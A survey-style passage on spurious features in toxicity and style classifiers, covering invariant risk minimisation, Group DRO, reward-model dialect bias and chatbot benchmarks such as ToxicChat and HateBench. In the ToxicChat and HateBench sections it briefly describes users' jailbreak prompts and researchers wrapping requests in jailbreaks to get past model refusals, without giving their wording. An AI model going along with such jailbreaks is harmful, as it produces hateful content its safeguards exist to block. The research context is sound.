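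Dialect bias also appears in reward models, which score texts by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these models in best-of-n selection and reward-guided decoding. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for African American Language than for White Mainstream English. The models often gave the African American Language versions of texts lower scores and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. Even a 4% loss of accuracy can matter, because best-of-n selection and reward-guided decoding apply the models' preference to every reply.

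### Style classifiers that learn the topic

Topic is an obvious spurious feature for a style classifier, because style, unlike toxicity, is supposed to be separate from what a text says. If the formal training texts are office emails and the informal ones are chats about football, a classifier can do well on both by detecting whether a text is about football.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured this with English Bible translations, which express the same passages in different styles. They trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model with a classifier on top, to tell two translations apart, and varied how many passages the translations shared in the training data. With C for the passage and S for the style label, they define the overlap as

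α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the label, and I(C; S) is how much knowing the passage reduces it. α is the share of each translation's passages that also appear in the other. The passage determines the label at α = 0, where each passage appears in only one translation, and provides no information about it at α = 1, where every passage appears in both. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

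| Overlap in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 0.4 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 94.9 | 63.8 | 55.3 |
| α = 0.4 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 75.5 |
| α = 1 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 86.7 |

The classifier trained without content overlap (α = 0) scored 94.9% on data like its own, but little better than chance when content no longer predicted the attribute. The one trained with full overlap (α = 1) scored between 85% and 89% throughout. A developer who saw only the first column would choose the wrong classifier. Liu, Du and colleagues also tried to match passages across translations using only the classifiers' internal representations. They succeeded more than 70% of the time for α = 0 and less than 10% for α = 1, so training with shared content had removed most of the information about content. However, their evidence comes from one model and one rather unusual book.

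Researchers often train style representations by asking whether two texts have the same author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that an author tends to write about the same topics, so these representations can encode topic as well as style. They found that controlling for content with conversation labels gave representations that captured style more independently of content than controlling for the texts' broader domain or using no control.

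When such a classifier steers generation, it changes the subject of the text instead of its style. Suppose a user wants a formal match report and the text so far is "Yesterday the". The language model gives "striker" a probability of 0.40 and "committee" 0.10, and the email-and-football classifier gives them formality scores of 0.20 and 0.95. Neither word is more formal than the other, but multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.080 for "striker" and 0.095 for "committee". "Committee" therefore becomes the more likely of the two, which moves the text away from the match and toward a meeting.

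Xu and colleagues found off-topic continuations that fit this pattern, but they found them in toxicity control, so the argument for style control rests mainly on the formula. GeDi's book-opening test is some evidence against this argument, but its positive and negative training reviews shared a subject, so their overlap was high. The problem should be worst when a developer collects each style from a different source, which is a convenient way to get labels.

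### Whether larger pretrained classifiers avoid the problem

In principle, larger pretrained models need surface features less because they understand text better. Suppose pretraining raises the agreement between meaning and label in the first example from 75% to 97%. The weight of meaning becomes ln(0.97/0.03), or 3.48, which exceeds the surface feature's 2.94. The classifier then follows meaning whenever the two conflict, and its accuracy is 97% in both training and deployment.

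However, the surface feature keeps its full weight. A harmless text gets a toxicity score of 0.002 without the surface feature and 0.37 with it. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 accepts both versions, but the filter of Welbl and colleagues, which has a threshold of 0.01, would reject the second. A larger model can therefore be accurate by the usual measure and still block too much harmless text under a strict threshold.

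Sabadin and colleagues compared two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They measured how well each model ranked implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs or swearing, above harmless look-alikes, such as replies that quote hate in order to oppose it. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a random hateful case outscores a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Across nine languages, the smaller model averaged 0.65 and the larger 0.81. On English, the smaller model flagged 41% of the harmless look-alikes and missed 15% of the implicit hate, while the larger model flagged 26% and missed 9%.

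That is a clear benefit from size, but 26% is still a lot of over-blocking, and size barely helped in two languages. AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin script. Other factors matter too, since PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters, flagged 61% of the English look-alikes. All three models were designed to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so this test was outside their intended task. The researchers also have ties to a company that sells moderation systems, which gives them an interest in showing that current ones rely on surface form.

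The four models that Wang and Song tested did better, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) above 0.95. These models received instructions instead of fine-tuning on labelled comments, so they had less opportunity to pick up the quirks of one collection. RoBERTa-large was also pretrained, but it was still close to chance after fine-tuning on confounded data. These results don't show that prompting alone explains the difference, since the models and tasks also differ.

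The prompted models still had one bias, in the opposite direction from the old one. On identical templates, two of the four missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Hy4 Preview, the model with the larger gap, treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike and the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Fine-tuned classifiers had shown a similar gap in 2021. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt, the gaps shrank to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

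## Training on several text sources to remove unstable features

Ordinary training pools labelled texts from all sources, whereas invariant learning keeps the sources separate and favours features that have the same relationship with the label in each. Suppose bad grammar is correlated with toxicity on Reddit but not in *New York Times* comments, while insults are correlated with toxicity in both. A single classifier that must be the best possible for each source cannot rely on grammar.

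Researchers call each source an environment. It can be a website, a year, a group of writers or any other subset of the data with its own distribution of texts, p_e(x). Zheng and colleagues also treat every prompt to a language model as an environment. They hope that a relationship that holds in all the training environments will also hold in the model's replies. Invariant learning requires a given text to have the same correct label in every environment, so it is a remedy for covariate shift but not for definition shift.

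### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a training objective. They split the classifier into a representation Φ, which converts an input into features, and a final classifier w, which converts the features into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is

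minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e.

This differs from ordinary training only in the condition, which requires the same w to be the best final classifier in each environment separately. That is possible only if the features relate to the label in the same way in every environment.

In the previous section's invented example, a comment's meaning agreed with its label 75% of the time and a surface feature agreed 95% of the time. Suppose the comments come from two equally large sources, and the surface feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in source A and 99% in source B. Its best weight is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 in A and ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 in B, so no single weight is best for both. Meaning agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sources, so its best weight is 1.10 in each. IRM therefore keeps meaning and drops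 the surface feature, even though the surface feature is the better predictor in each source.

The condition is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

Σ [R_e(Φ) + β · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

Here Φ outputs the log-odds, w is a number that multiplies them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if making all predictions slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment. A classifier that uses only the surface feature and gives it the same weight in both sources is overconfident in A and underconfident in B, so its penalty is positive.

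Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on classifying images of handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels, so that the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, and coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, colour agreed only 10% of the time. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% of a model that saw only greyscale images.

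### Three other penalties

Zheng and colleagues used three other penalties. Each adds a term to the summed loss, again with a strength β.

V-REx penalises differences between the losses:

Σ R_e(θ) + β · Var(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ)), for m environments.

The table compares two classifiers on sources A and B.

| Classifier | Loss in A | Loss in B | Sum | Variance of losses (V-REx) | Sum of squared derivatives (IRMv1) |
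|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface feature only | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Meaning only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, training strongly favors the surface feature. It favors meaning once the penalty weight β exceeds about 43 for V-REx or 21 for IRMv1. However, a classifier that gives every text a probability of 0.5 also has zero penalty, since its loss is the same on every source. Real features are never perfectly stable, so a very strong penalty can push a classifier towards these uninformative predictions.

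MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) and CORAL (correlation alignment) compare the representations instead of the losses. Let a and a′ stand for the feature vectors of texts from one environment and b and b′ for those from another. With averages taken over pairs of texts,

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b), where k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²).

The function k is near 1 for similar vectors and near 0 for very different ones, and γ controls how quickly it falls. If texts resemble others from their own environment more than those from the other environment, MMD is large. CORAL compares only the covariance matrices C of the d features:

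CORAL = ‖C_A − C_B‖² / d², where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance. Suppose 30% of the comments in one source are toxic and 5% in the other. A feature that captured toxicity perfectly would have different distributions in the two sources, so both MMD and CORAL would penalise it. V-REx can similarly penalise the correct classifier, which has a higher loss on one source if readers disagree more about the texts there.

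### Making environments out of one collection

Many collections do not come with useful environments. A random split doesn't help because both halves follow the same distribution. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose EVIAN ("environments via negativa"), which has three steps:

1. Corrupt every training text in a way that destroys whatever makes it toxic but preserves spurious information.
2. Train a predictor of the original labels on the corrupted texts. If the corruption worked, anything this predictor gets right comes from spurious features.
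3. Sort the texts by its predictions, cut the list into equal groups, and use the groups as environments for training an invariant classifier on the original texts.

They tried two corruptions. One scrambles the words, on the assumption that toxicity depends on their order. For example, the statement "we shouldn't respect" a minority and the question "shouldn't we respect" a minority contain the same words. In practice, the predictor for this corruption was a logistic regression on the 1,000 most common words. The other discards the text and keeps only metadata, which consists of the annotators' labels for which identities a comment mentions and whether it is sexually explicit.

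Neither corruption clearly does what the first step requires. "Idiot" is an insult in any word order, so a predictor trained on scrambled comments still has plenty of real evidence of toxicity. Sexual explicitness can also be part of what makes a comment toxic. Because EVIAN sorts comments by predicted toxicity, its groups will usually contain different shares of toxic comments, and MMD and CORAL penalise the right features when those shares differ.

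### Experiments with a planted feature

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, on CivilComments. In their first two experiments, they planted a spurious feature and compared ERM with V-REx. They balanced the classes and flipped 25% of the labels, which made the planted feature more predictive of the label relative to the comment's meaning.

In one experiment, the unstable feature was a special token at the start of each comment. The token agreed with the label with probability π, set to 0.9 in one training environment and 0.99 in the other. For balanced classes, the correlation between token and label is 2π − 1, so it should be 0.80 and 0.98. Zheng and colleagues report 0.72 and 0.88, which do not follow from the procedure they describe. They also varied the correlation in the test data. All the classifiers got worse as the correlation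 moved away from its training level, but V-REx held up better than ERM. A stronger penalty helped when the shift was large and made little difference when it was small.

The grammar experiment was closer to a real shift. GPT-3 rewrote the toxic training comments with grammatical mistakes, so they averaged 6.1 errors, while the harmless ones averaged 1.8. In the test data it rewrote the harmless comments instead, so toxic comments averaged 1.6 errors and harmless ones 6.4. The two environments were comments with more errors than the median and comments with fewer.

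| Training | β | Accuracy | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| V-REx, random environments | 100 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| V-REx, environments by grammar | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| V-REx, environments by grammar | 20 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| V-REx, environments by grammar | 50 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| V-REx, environments by grammar | 100 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The best invariant classifier was 16% accurate, more than twice as accurate as ERM but far below the 50% expected from random guessing. This was a favourable test, because Zheng and colleagues chose the environments knowing what the spurious feature was. V-REx reduced the classifier's dependence on grammar but did not come close to removing it.

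### Experiments on text from GPT-3

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues did not plant any unstable features in the data. They trained the classifiers on 80% of 28,000 comments and tested them on two sets of GPT-3 output. For the first set, GPT-3 continued sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For the second, called "personification", a template asked GPT-3 for a creative but controversial (or hateful) statement by someone in a heated conversation, such as a librarian talking about religion. Each set had 200 prompts with five outputs per prompt. Three crowdworkers labelled each text in a random sample of the outputs.

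They combined V-REx, MMD and CORAL with five ways of splitting the comments into two environments: at random, by date, by the number of identities mentioned, and with each of two versions of EVIAN. They chose β for each of the 15 resulting variants in two ways. The first used only the comments. They held out one environment, trained on the others, and picked the β that gave the lowest loss on the held-out one. The second used labelled samples of the GPT-3 text, which a developer would not have before deployment.

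| Choice of β | Training | RealToxicityPrompts: loss | F1 | Personification: loss | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | ERM (no β) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Comments only | 15 invariant variants (range) | 0.63–0.67 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.89–1.08 | 0.16–0.19 |
| GPT-3 samples | ERM (no β) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3 samples | V-REx, split by identities | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
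| GPT-3 samples | V-REx, EVIAN with metadata | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

(The ERM figures differ slightly because choosing β on GPT-3 text used up half of it, leaving the other half for testing.)

No invariant method significantly beat ERM on either set when tuning used only the comments. This is the most important result for a developer who has not yet deployed the filter.

With tuning on GPT-3 samples, Zheng and colleagues report one significant improvement. V-REx with the metadata version of EVIAN cut the loss on personification from 1.02 to 0.69. However, a classifier that gives every text a probability of 0.5 also has a loss of 0.69. F1 averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over five runs, so the difference from ERM's 0.14 could easily be chance. The improvement is also the best result of 15 variants, so some luck is likely. The penalty most likely made wrong predictions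 less confident without making many of them right, which would help somewhat in steering but little in a filter with a threshold.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the best invariant classifier's loss varied less between kinds of personification prompt than the ERM classifier's loss did. Less confident predictions would also reduce this variation.

### What the low scores on personification measure

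The fall in F1 from 0.54 to 0.16 looks like strong evidence that the classifier fails on unfamiliar text. Perspective API shows a similar fall. Zheng and colleagues measured its agreement with the crowdworkers by Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It was 0.36 on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.15 on personification. But F1 and kappa depend on the share of toxic texts as well as on the classifier. A classifier that misses 40% of toxic texts and flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.50 if half the texts are toxic, but an F1 of 0.34 and a kappa of 0.29 if 5% are.

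A lower base rate probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because ERM's loss rose from 0.64 to 0.99 and its ECE from 0.10 to 0.31. If the classifier's worst mistakes are toxic texts it classifies as harmless, fewer toxic texts would lower the average loss. A higher base rate could raise the loss, but with fixed error rates it would also raise F1.

Careless annotation is an even weaker explanation for Perspective API's lower agreement with the crowdworkers on the personification set, because the crowdworkers agreed with each other more on that set than on RealToxicityPrompts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree only by chance, was 0.72 on personification and 0.36 on RealToxicityPrompts. The crowdworkers' disagreement on RealToxicityPrompts limits how well any classifier can score there.

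The crowdworkers may have applied a different standard from the people who labelled CivilComments. In one personification output, a chef calls sports a waste of time and energy. The crowdworkers labelled it toxic, and Perspective API gave it a score of 0.31. If the CivilComments annotators would have labelled such a remark non-toxic, part of the fall is due to definition shift, which no training method based on a fixed set of labels can correct.

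The threshold may also matter. Zheng and colleagues print ten personification outputs with their crowdworker labels and Perspective API scores. The crowdworkers called five of them toxic, and Perspective API scored all five below 0.5. Flagging scores of 0.30 or higher would have matched the crowdworkers on nine of the ten. Ten hand-picked texts are weak evidence, but they suggest that Perspective API ranked these outputs better than a kappa of 0.15 implies.

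The classifiers and the crowdworkers did disagree more on personification, but the experiment does not establish how much of this disagreement came from spurious features. This uncertainty also affects how we read the negative result, because invariant training can repair only the errors that spurious features cause.

### Theoretical limits and the problem of tuning

There are also general reasons to expect little from these methods. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features relate to the label the same way in every environment and others vary by environment. They assumed unlimited data, so their results come from the training objective itself, not from a shortage of examples.

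In the linear case, IRM finds the right classifier if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, it relies on unstable features, and there can be a classifier that uses only those features and has a lower training loss than the ideal one. Two environments are therefore enough for one unstable dimension. Planting a token is about as close as an experiment on text can get to having a single unstable dimension, but comments and chatbot replies differ in many ways, including length, layout and politeness.

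The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a classifier that almost minimises the penalised objective and matches the ideal classifier almost exactly on the training environments, but behaves like one trained with ERM on sufficiently different environments. If the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The same results hold for related objectives, including the penalty on the variance of losses. The proof does not show that training will find this classifier, but it does mean that a low penalty in training guarantees little about behaviour in other environments. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports a case where IRMv1's penalty was close to zero and the predictions were still not invariant.

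Choosing β is also difficult. In their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods, including IRM, MMD, CORAL and ERM, on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and put the same effort into tuning each method. Carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art. They concluded that many published gains may come from inconsistent tuning, and that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

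They argue that tuning on the test distribution is not a valid benchmark, because a method with unrestricted access to labelled test data could simply train on them. The same objection applies to the one significant gain in Zheng and colleagues' main experiment. A developer who has labelled samples of the chatbot's replies can add them to the training data, but the experiment did not compare V-REx with ERM trained that way.

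### A stable feature can still be the wrong one

Even when invariant training works as intended, it keeps whatever features are stable across the training environments, which may not be the ones that make a text toxic. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) found an example in CivilComments. They sampled comments so that mentioning a given identity went with toxicity 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. They used a logistic regression classifier on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning.

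When the correlation reversed, IRM was more accurate than ERM for three of the four identities: 58.1% versus 48.2% for comments about Black people, 57.0% versus 48.6% for Muslims, and 60.5% versus 55.7% for LGBTQ people. It was no more accurate for comments about mental illness or intellectual disability. On text like the training data, IRM was 3 to 6 points less accurate than ERM. Adragna and colleagues chose the settings using the test distribution, so these figures are probably optimistic. They estimated that a fully invariant classifier could reach 80%.

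To identify the stable feature that IRM had found, they represented each comment as either the sum or the average of its word vectors. Both contain much the same information about meaning, but a sum grows with the number of words. With sums, IRM scored 62.3% on the reversed test. With averages, it scored 50.0%, which is chance, on both the reversed test and text like the training data. The best candidate for the stable feature is therefore comment length.

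Length predicts toxicity in both environments because both come from the same news platform. A chatbot's replies vary in length for other reasons, such as what the user asked for, so a classifier that relies on length will fail on them. Training on several environments can remove length as a feature only if they differ in how length relates to toxicity, and a developer would have to suspect length before arranging that difference.

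### When the developer can name the feature

Invariant training looks much better when the developer knows what to remove. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted spurious features in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions in three ways. They made the feature depend on the label, made both depend on a hidden common cause, or selected texts in which the two agreed. When the correlation reversed, invariant risk minimization (IRM) beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all nine combinations of text type and method. On data like the training data, IRM did worse than ERM by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

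They also used the naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test set, gender always contradicted the stereotype. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM.

Features with their own meaning were harder to remove. When Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews as misleading clues to sentiment, a moderate penalty raised accuracy from 73.9% to only 74.5%. A penalty ten times stronger made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy to 70.4%.

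These results are consistent with the negative result on GPT-3 text. Grunenwald and colleagues knew the feature and built environments in which its strength varied, and IRM reduced to ERM when they removed that variation. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, which can satisfy the penalty in many more ways without becoming invariant.

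A developer who can label the spurious feature has a simpler option, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). It divides the training texts into groups and minimises the loss of the worst one:

minimise over θ the largest R_g(θ) among all groups g.

WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, includes a version of CivilComments whose groups each combine an identity with a label. One group, for example, contains harmless comments that mention Muslims. A classifier that flags every mention of Muslims has a high loss on that group, no matter how small the group is.

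In the invented example where a surface feature agrees with the label in 95% of comments, one group would contain those comments and the other would contain the remaining 5%. Group DRO ends up weighting the two groups equally. In the reweighted data, the feature agrees with the label half the time, so its best weight is zero and the classifier uses meaning alone.

Group DRO works only if some group contains enough comments in which the surface feature is misleading. Suppose the groups are the sources A and B instead. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst group's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the groups' losses. In any weighted average of A and B, the feature agrees with the label between 90% and 99% of the time, so the classifier keeps using it.

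Grunenwald and colleagues describe JTT ("just train twice"), a method that does not need group labels. It trains an ordinary classifier, then trains again with more weight on the texts the first one got wrong. In the invented example, those texts are exactly the 5% of comments where the surface feature misleads. In real data, they also include comments with wrong labels, which then get more weight too.

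The evidence that IRM helps with naturally occurring shifts remains weak. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training on the WILDS benchmark. IRM also had limited benefit in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, when the environments were existing genres of text. It did better when researchers built the environments around a known bias.

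## From human comments to chatbot conversations and machine-written text

In a chatbot, a classifier trained on human comments has to score two unfamiliar kinds of text, users' messages and the model's replies. Researchers have labelled samples of both, so we can measure these natural shifts without artificially adding a feature to the text.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama Guard* that judging prompts and judging replies are different tasks. In one of their examples, only the reply is harmful: a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. They say tools built to moderate online comments are poorly suited to chatbots, partly because the tools do not distinguish the user's role from the chatbot's and partly because each tool enforces a fixed policy.

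### What users type

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of comment classifiers on prompts, sampled the first messages that people typed into an online demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. Of its 10,166 prompts, 7.1% are toxic. Four researchers labelled the data. To save effort, they counted any prompt that Perspective API scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading it, and they report results only for the human-labelled prompts in the test half.

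| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, recommended threshold of 0.7 | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI moderation, its own flag | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 |

Perspective API's figures correspond to about 11 flagged prompts in the test half, 10 of them correctly flagged. The test half contained more than 350 toxic prompts, so as a prompt filter it would have missed almost all of them. HateBERT's flags, by contrast, were correct less often than random flags would have been.

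The pre-screening cannot have lowered Perspective API's precision, because a prompt that scores below 0.037 is never flagged at the 0.7 threshold. It could only have inflated recall, since any toxic prompt the screen discarded counts as harmless. In a trial, the screen missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%.

Lin and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-base on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The table gives averages over five runs.

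| Training text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen (includes statements written by GPT-3) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (web sentences) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at conversational systems) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| These four and two others combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat's own training half | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

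The model is the same throughout, so the gap between 28.4 and 72.1 comes from the training data. More varied training data did not close the gap, and the combination scored lower than ConvAbuse alone, the outside dataset closest to chatbot prompts. However, ConvAbuse's F1 varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 8.0).

Part of the gap comes from jailbreak attempts rather than ordinary shift. In these prompts, which make up about a quarter of the toxic ones, a user tries to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. The classifier trained on the combination caught 5.1% of them, and the one trained on ToxicChat caught 83.5%. On the remaining toxic prompts, recall is roughly 48% for the combination and 64% for ToxicChat, which is half the gap in the table. Retraining should therefore help less than the overall figures suggest if a chatbot's users are unlikely to attempt jailbreaks.

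All these labels describe prompts, so the results apply directly to input filters but only indirectly to controlling what the model writes. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on Vicuna's replies instead of the prompts, and its F1 was 63.3. But it still predicted whether the prompt was toxic, so a polite refusal would count as a sign of toxicity.

### Wrong threshold or wrong ranking

A classifier with a recall of 2.7% may rank toxic prompts above harmless ones but score nearly all the toxic ones below the threshold, or it may rank the prompts badly. Precision and recall at one threshold look the same in both cases, but moving the threshold can fix only the first.

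We can separate the two for OpenAI's moderation service because Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) ignored its flag and used its highest category score in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. They reported recall at fixed false-positive rates on the test half of ToxicChat, which has 362 toxic and 4,721 harmless prompts in the version they used. We used those counts to estimate the precision in the middle two rows.

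| Decision rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own flag | 12% | 84% |
| OpenAI's score, flagging 1% of harmless prompts | 39% | about 75% |
| OpenAI's score, flagging 10% of harmless prompts | 86% | about 40% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 69% | 76% |

The flag's low recall is largely due to its threshold, since lowering the threshold more than triples recall and reduces precision only modestly. But at about the same precision, the classifier trained on ToxicChat catches 69% of toxic prompts while OpenAI's score catches 39%, and changing the threshold can't close that gap. The comparison is approximate because Hu and colleagues scored the whole test half, including prompts that nobody had read, and OpenAI may have updated its service between the two studies.

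Perspective API probably has both faults too. In Lin and colleagues' trial, higher scores from moderation services generally meant a higher chance of toxicity, but no threshold separated toxic from non-toxic text well.

Knowing that a classifier will be used on chatbot prompts is also not enough to predict its performance. Hu and colleagues labelled a second set of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations recorded through a website that included the Vicuna demo. Using OpenAI's score, they detected 82% of the toxic prompts in this set while flagging 1% of harmless ones, compared with 39% of toxic prompts in ToxicChat. The researchers attribute the difference to ambiguity, because 71.5% of the toxic prompts in their LMSYS sample scored above 0.5, compared with 14.9% in ToxicChat.

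Results on OpenAI's own moderation test set also show that a classifier's performance depends on the dataset. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports that Perspective API has 55% recall and 82% precision on that set. *AEGIS* (2024) reports that OpenAI's service also does better on it than on ToxicChat.

### What models write

An output filter has to judge the model's replies, and the largest measurement of this kind concerns hate speech. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to write about each of 34 identity groups, using three positive or neutral prompts and three negative ones, such as a request for something toxic. To get text from models that often refuse, they also wrapped each request in two jailbreak prompts; they were not trying to fool the classifiers at this stage. After they removed the refusals, 7,838 samples remained, and three annotators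 labelled 3,641 of them hateful.

Perspective API's F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from GPT-4. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 0.905 to 0.658. TweetHate, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, hardly fell at all, from 0.840 to 0.824. (F1 here is the average of two scores, one for the hateful class and one for the harmless class.)

Shen and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that GPT-4's samples were less readable, less natural and more varied in vocabulary, which might confuse a classifier. The second is that 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. The profanity was often used for emphasis, as in describing a group as "f\*\*king amazing".

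Their figures support the second explanation, at least for Perspective API. It classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples correctly but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Combining these rates with the F1 scores and class sizes gives a recall on hateful samples of about 94% for GPT-3.5 and 98% for GPT-4, so it did not miss more of GPT-4's hate. Almost all of the decline is over-blocking, whereas text that was simply harder to understand should have produced more misses as well.

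The false-positive rates, 18.5% and 53.7%, are also very close to the shares of harmless samples with profanity, 17% and 53%. This would happen if Perspective API flagged the profane samples and passed the rest, though the matching totals do not prove that it did. Classifiers handled HateCheck's harmless swearing almost perfectly, which seems to count against this explanation. But HateBench's harmless samples swear while talking about an identity group, so they combine two features that accompany hate in human comments.

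The mix of samples accounts for a small part of the drop in Perspective API's score. Hateful samples made up 72% of GPT-3.5's total and 31% of GPT-4's. If Perspective API had kept its GPT-3.5 error rates, it would have scored about 0.84 on GPT-4's mix. The rest of the drop, from 0.84 to 0.62, came from worse classification.

### When machine-written text is easier

Shen and colleagues also ran the eight classifiers on human comments about the same identity groups, from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Most did worse on these comments than on the machine-written text. Perspective API scored 0.679 on the human comments, TweetHate 0.742 and OpenAI's service 0.632. F1 was higher on the machine-written text in 46 of the 48 pairs of a classifier and a language model. One of the two exceptions is Perspective API on GPT-4, the best-known figure from HateBench.

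*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) also reports that toxicity detection was 20% more accurate on text from GPT-3, which made up 40% of the test data, than on text written by humans. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) suggests a reason. When versions of Llama 3 and Qwen rewrote neutral sentences as toxic ones, they used a small, repetitive set of insults, so a classifier that recognises the common insults will do well on such text.

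These comparisons are all limited because researchers asked the models for toxic text. Models told to be toxic tend to produce obviously toxic text, whereas a chatbot's offensive answer to an ordinary question may not contain an insult. Zheng and colleagues found much lower scores when GPT-3 wrote "controversial" statements for characters in a heated conversation. Different annotators also labelled the human-written and machine-written collections in HateBench, so definition shift may explain some of the gap. Still, the evidence rules out a general rule that toxicity is harder to detect when a machine wrote the text. How explicit the toxicity is and how harmless text uses strong language appear to matter more than who wrote it.

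### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They reran the classifiers on the original samples, then generated new samples from the original six models and three newer ones (GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-Instruct).

On the original samples, both of the main patterns held. The table shows F1 for four of the classifiers.

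| Classifier | Study | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Shen and colleagues | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| Perspective API | Becker and colleagues | 0.933 | 0.613 | 0.484 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | Shen and colleagues | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | Becker and colleagues | 0.913 | 0.608 | 0.593 |
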